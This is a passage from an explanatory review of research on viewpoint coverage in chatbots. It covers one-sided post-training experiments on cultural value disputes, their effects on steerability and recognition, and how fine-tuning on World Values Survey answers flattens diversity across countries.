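The eight chatbots averaged 0.39 without weights and 0.48 with them. An imaginary chatbot that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52 with weights, and seven of the eight scored lower. Their answers therefore often failed to satisfy both minorities and the largest group. The threshold may be partly responsible, because a person who sees their view presented as one of six might not feel "mostly represented". Taking the best answer from any of the eight chatbots raised the unweighted score to 0.69, so some views missing from one chatbot were available from another.

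These results are compatible with the finding that post-training makes answers more comprehensive. An answer that covered exactly one viewpoint would score 0.17 on average, so if base models usually take one side, the chatbots' 0.39 would be an improvement. Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't test base models, so they can't show whether it was. Their results do show that these chatbots' answers don't routinely cover the whole range of opinion.

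Balance also differs from coverage. Among the seven chatbots that an earlier study had rated for political slant, those that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is plausible because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most positions. But a higher coverage score isn't always an improvement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system can raise its coverage just by producing more views, including ones that nobody supports.

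A chatbot may also leave out a view that it would have mentioned to someone else. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared chatbot answers with the claims people made in natural discussions and found that coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. The model could evidently have given the missing views, but it left them out in response to the user.

Users can recover some missing views by asking for them, but only if the model can still respond to the request. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared human and generated book reviews. In every model tested, prompting with personas brought out more of the human reviewers' topics than increasing the randomness did. With personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics. Coverage of whole perspectives, meaning the combinations of points that reviewers typically make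 together, was considerably lower.

### Training models towards one side of a dispute

Dierking and colleagues tested whether post-training can remove that ability. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options. In one question, a traveller can plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six conflicts between cultural values, such as personal choice versus duty to the group, and deference to authority versus an equal say for everyone.

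For each dispute, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards one side and another copy towards the opposite side. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 with SFT, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They reserved all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

The table gives three measures for Llama 3.1, averaged over the twelve copies. The default is the option the model chooses when the prompt names no side. Steerability is the share of questions on which it follows an instruction to answer from either side. Recognition is the share on which it can identify which option expresses each side.

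| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default changed almost completely early in the first pass through the training questions. Steerability took longer to disappear, though it had already fallen to 27% after 48 updates, about a tenth of a pass. By the end, Llama chose the trained side's option almost every time, even when explicitly told to take the other side. The effect was just as strong on questions about work and family, so the models had learned a general preference rather than memorised answers.

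A model can strongly favor one viewpoint by default and still express others when asked. DPO moved GPT-4.1 mini's default almost entirely to the trained side at every training strength, but steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest strength and fell below 25% at the strongest.

The default collapsed even when preferences weren't unanimous. When the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the questions, the reward models still learned to favour the majority side on nearly all of them. Under the weakest penalty for moving away from the starting model, Llama chose the majority side by default 93% of the time, about as often as with unanimous preferences (92%). With 45% of the answers reversed, the figure was 70%. This broadly agrees with the reward formula, which predicts that training will amplify a majority, but because the reversals were spread across questions, they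 don't reproduce a public that is divided on each one.

### Can't or won't?

A model told to take the other side might fail because it no longer knows what that side would choose, or because it knows but disregards the instruction. Dierking and colleagues found that in most cases where models failed to take a side, they also failed to recognize which option expressed it. Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. To test the connection, they took the Llama copies that had lost their steerability and trained them only to identify which side each option expressed. Steerability recovered to 95%, while the models' default answers mostly stayed as one-sided training had left them.

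This result is encouraging because a developer could apparently keep a chosen default and still let users ask for something else. It is weaker evidence that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. Dierking and colleagues note that the two tests used very similar prompts, so training on one may have directly helped with the other. Recognition also wasn't strictly necessary for steerability. Before training, Llama followed both sides on 88% of the questions but recognised both on only 76%, so it must have followed both sides on at least 12% of them without passing the recognition test.

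The recognition failures may also reflect a habit rather than lost knowledge. Both tests offered the same two options as the training questions. A model that has learned to pick the individualist option regardless of the prompt will fail both tests, even if it could explain the collectivist option well.

Free-text answers support this reading. The researchers removed the options, told the models to argue for the side they had been trained against, and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 7, where 7 means fully on the requested side and 4 means balanced. The average fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 at the end. Llama had almost stopped choosing the other side's option, but it could still argue for that side in its own words, though less strongly than before. After recognition training, the average over both sides was 6.63, though some copies often produced malformed answers. In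 this experiment, the opposing view was still in the model, but one-sided training had made it much harder to elicit.

A smaller experiment with real political disagreements gave a less clear result. Dierking and colleagues used Pew Research Center survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposing majorities. The untrained model already gave the liberal answer to 82% of them, and it could be steered to follow both groups on only 46%. One-sided SFT lowered this steerability to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. If losing recognition were the main cause of losing steerability, both should have fallen. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%, well above the original 46%.

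### From the experiment to commercial chatbots

The experiment shows that one-sided training can make a model lose steerability. Each copy started from the same model, and its default moved towards whichever side the researchers had chosen, so differences in pretraining text or prompts can't explain the change. This is much stronger causal evidence than comparing a finished chatbot with its base model.

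The study doesn't show that commercial training is this one-sided. Dierking and colleagues say they did not set out to characterise deployed models, whose training combines many objectives. A commercial dataset may contain a few thousand examples that favour one side of a dispute, alongside millions about code, recipes and travel. It may also contain many requests to adopt a role or argue a case, which might preserve steerability. Whatever training the study's models had already received had not removed this kind of steerability. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished chatbot, and Llama 3.1 could be steered to both sides on 88% of the questions before the researchers began.

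*Spectrum Tuning* found that released chatbots lose some ability to adapt to examples, but the loss seems recoverable. Sorensen and colleagues trained models on many answers from the same source at once, such as one person's survey responses or a series of random draws, so that the models had to learn the spread of the answers. Training instruction-tuned models this way cut their average distance from real distributions from 0.228 to 0.069 on datasets not used in the training. Base models trained the same way also reached 0.069, down from 0.083. The instruction-tuned models had evidently kept what they needed to relearn the task. But this took nearly 39,000 training sequences, which an ordinary user can't provide in a prompt.

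### Fitting models to national survey answers

If models represent some countries badly, an obvious remedy is to train them on what people in those countries say. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) examined the drawbacks of doing so in *Aligned but Flattened*. They used SFT to train six small instruction-tuned models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, with 20 respondents per country. They then had each model answer 31 questions as other respondents, described by country, age, class, education and similar traits.

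In this study, "alignment" means closeness to the answers of real people, not alignment training. For a question with $m$ ordered options, the similarity between answers $a$ and $b$ is

$$s(a,b)=1-\frac{|a-b|}{m-1}$$

For other questions, the similarity $s$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Cultural alignment is the average similarity between a simulated respondent's answer and the real person's. Diversity is the average of $1-s$ between simulated respondents from different countries. Both are scaled to run from 0 to 100.

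Training raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 before training to below 11 afterwards, compared with 37.9 for people. It fell to 0.5 in one version of Gemma 2 trained without the American and Australian data. That model gave practically the same answers whether it was playing a Nigerian or a New Zealander. But training made the answers for one Nigerian persona less accurate, with one model's alignment falling from 51.5 to 37.6.

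Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to *majority anchoring*, where a model settles on the dominant answer. Their figures are stronger evidence that the models settle on one answer than that this answer is the dominant one. People used an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the trained models used 1.1 to 1.7. But the trained models gave the most common human answer only 46% to 58% of the time, and a model anchored to the majority would have given it close to 100% of the time.

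When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of the real respondents said "somewhat", 27% "not very much" and 15% "not at all", which leaves about 4% for complete trust. Nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this option is a cautious compromise because it is close to most people's answers. The models had become more uniform, but by Zhang and colleagues' own similarity measure they had not settled on the best single answer. Always answering "not very much" would earn an average similarity of 0.74, while always answering "somewhat" would earn 0.79.

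Any good forecaster's answers would be narrower, which may explain part of the fall in diversity, but not a score near zero when the respondents come from 14 countries with very different values. Training on survey answers doesn't have to make a model less diverse. Skobelev and colleagues used such data to bring models close to the human match rate, and *Spectrum Tuning* improved the match on surveys not used in its training. *Spectrum Tuning* measured the probabilities of all the possible answers, which can include a 20% opinion even if the model never ranks it first, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted the answers that models gave. Zhang and colleagues also tested only SFT, so their results don't show whether preference training on the same surveys would have reduced diversity more or less.
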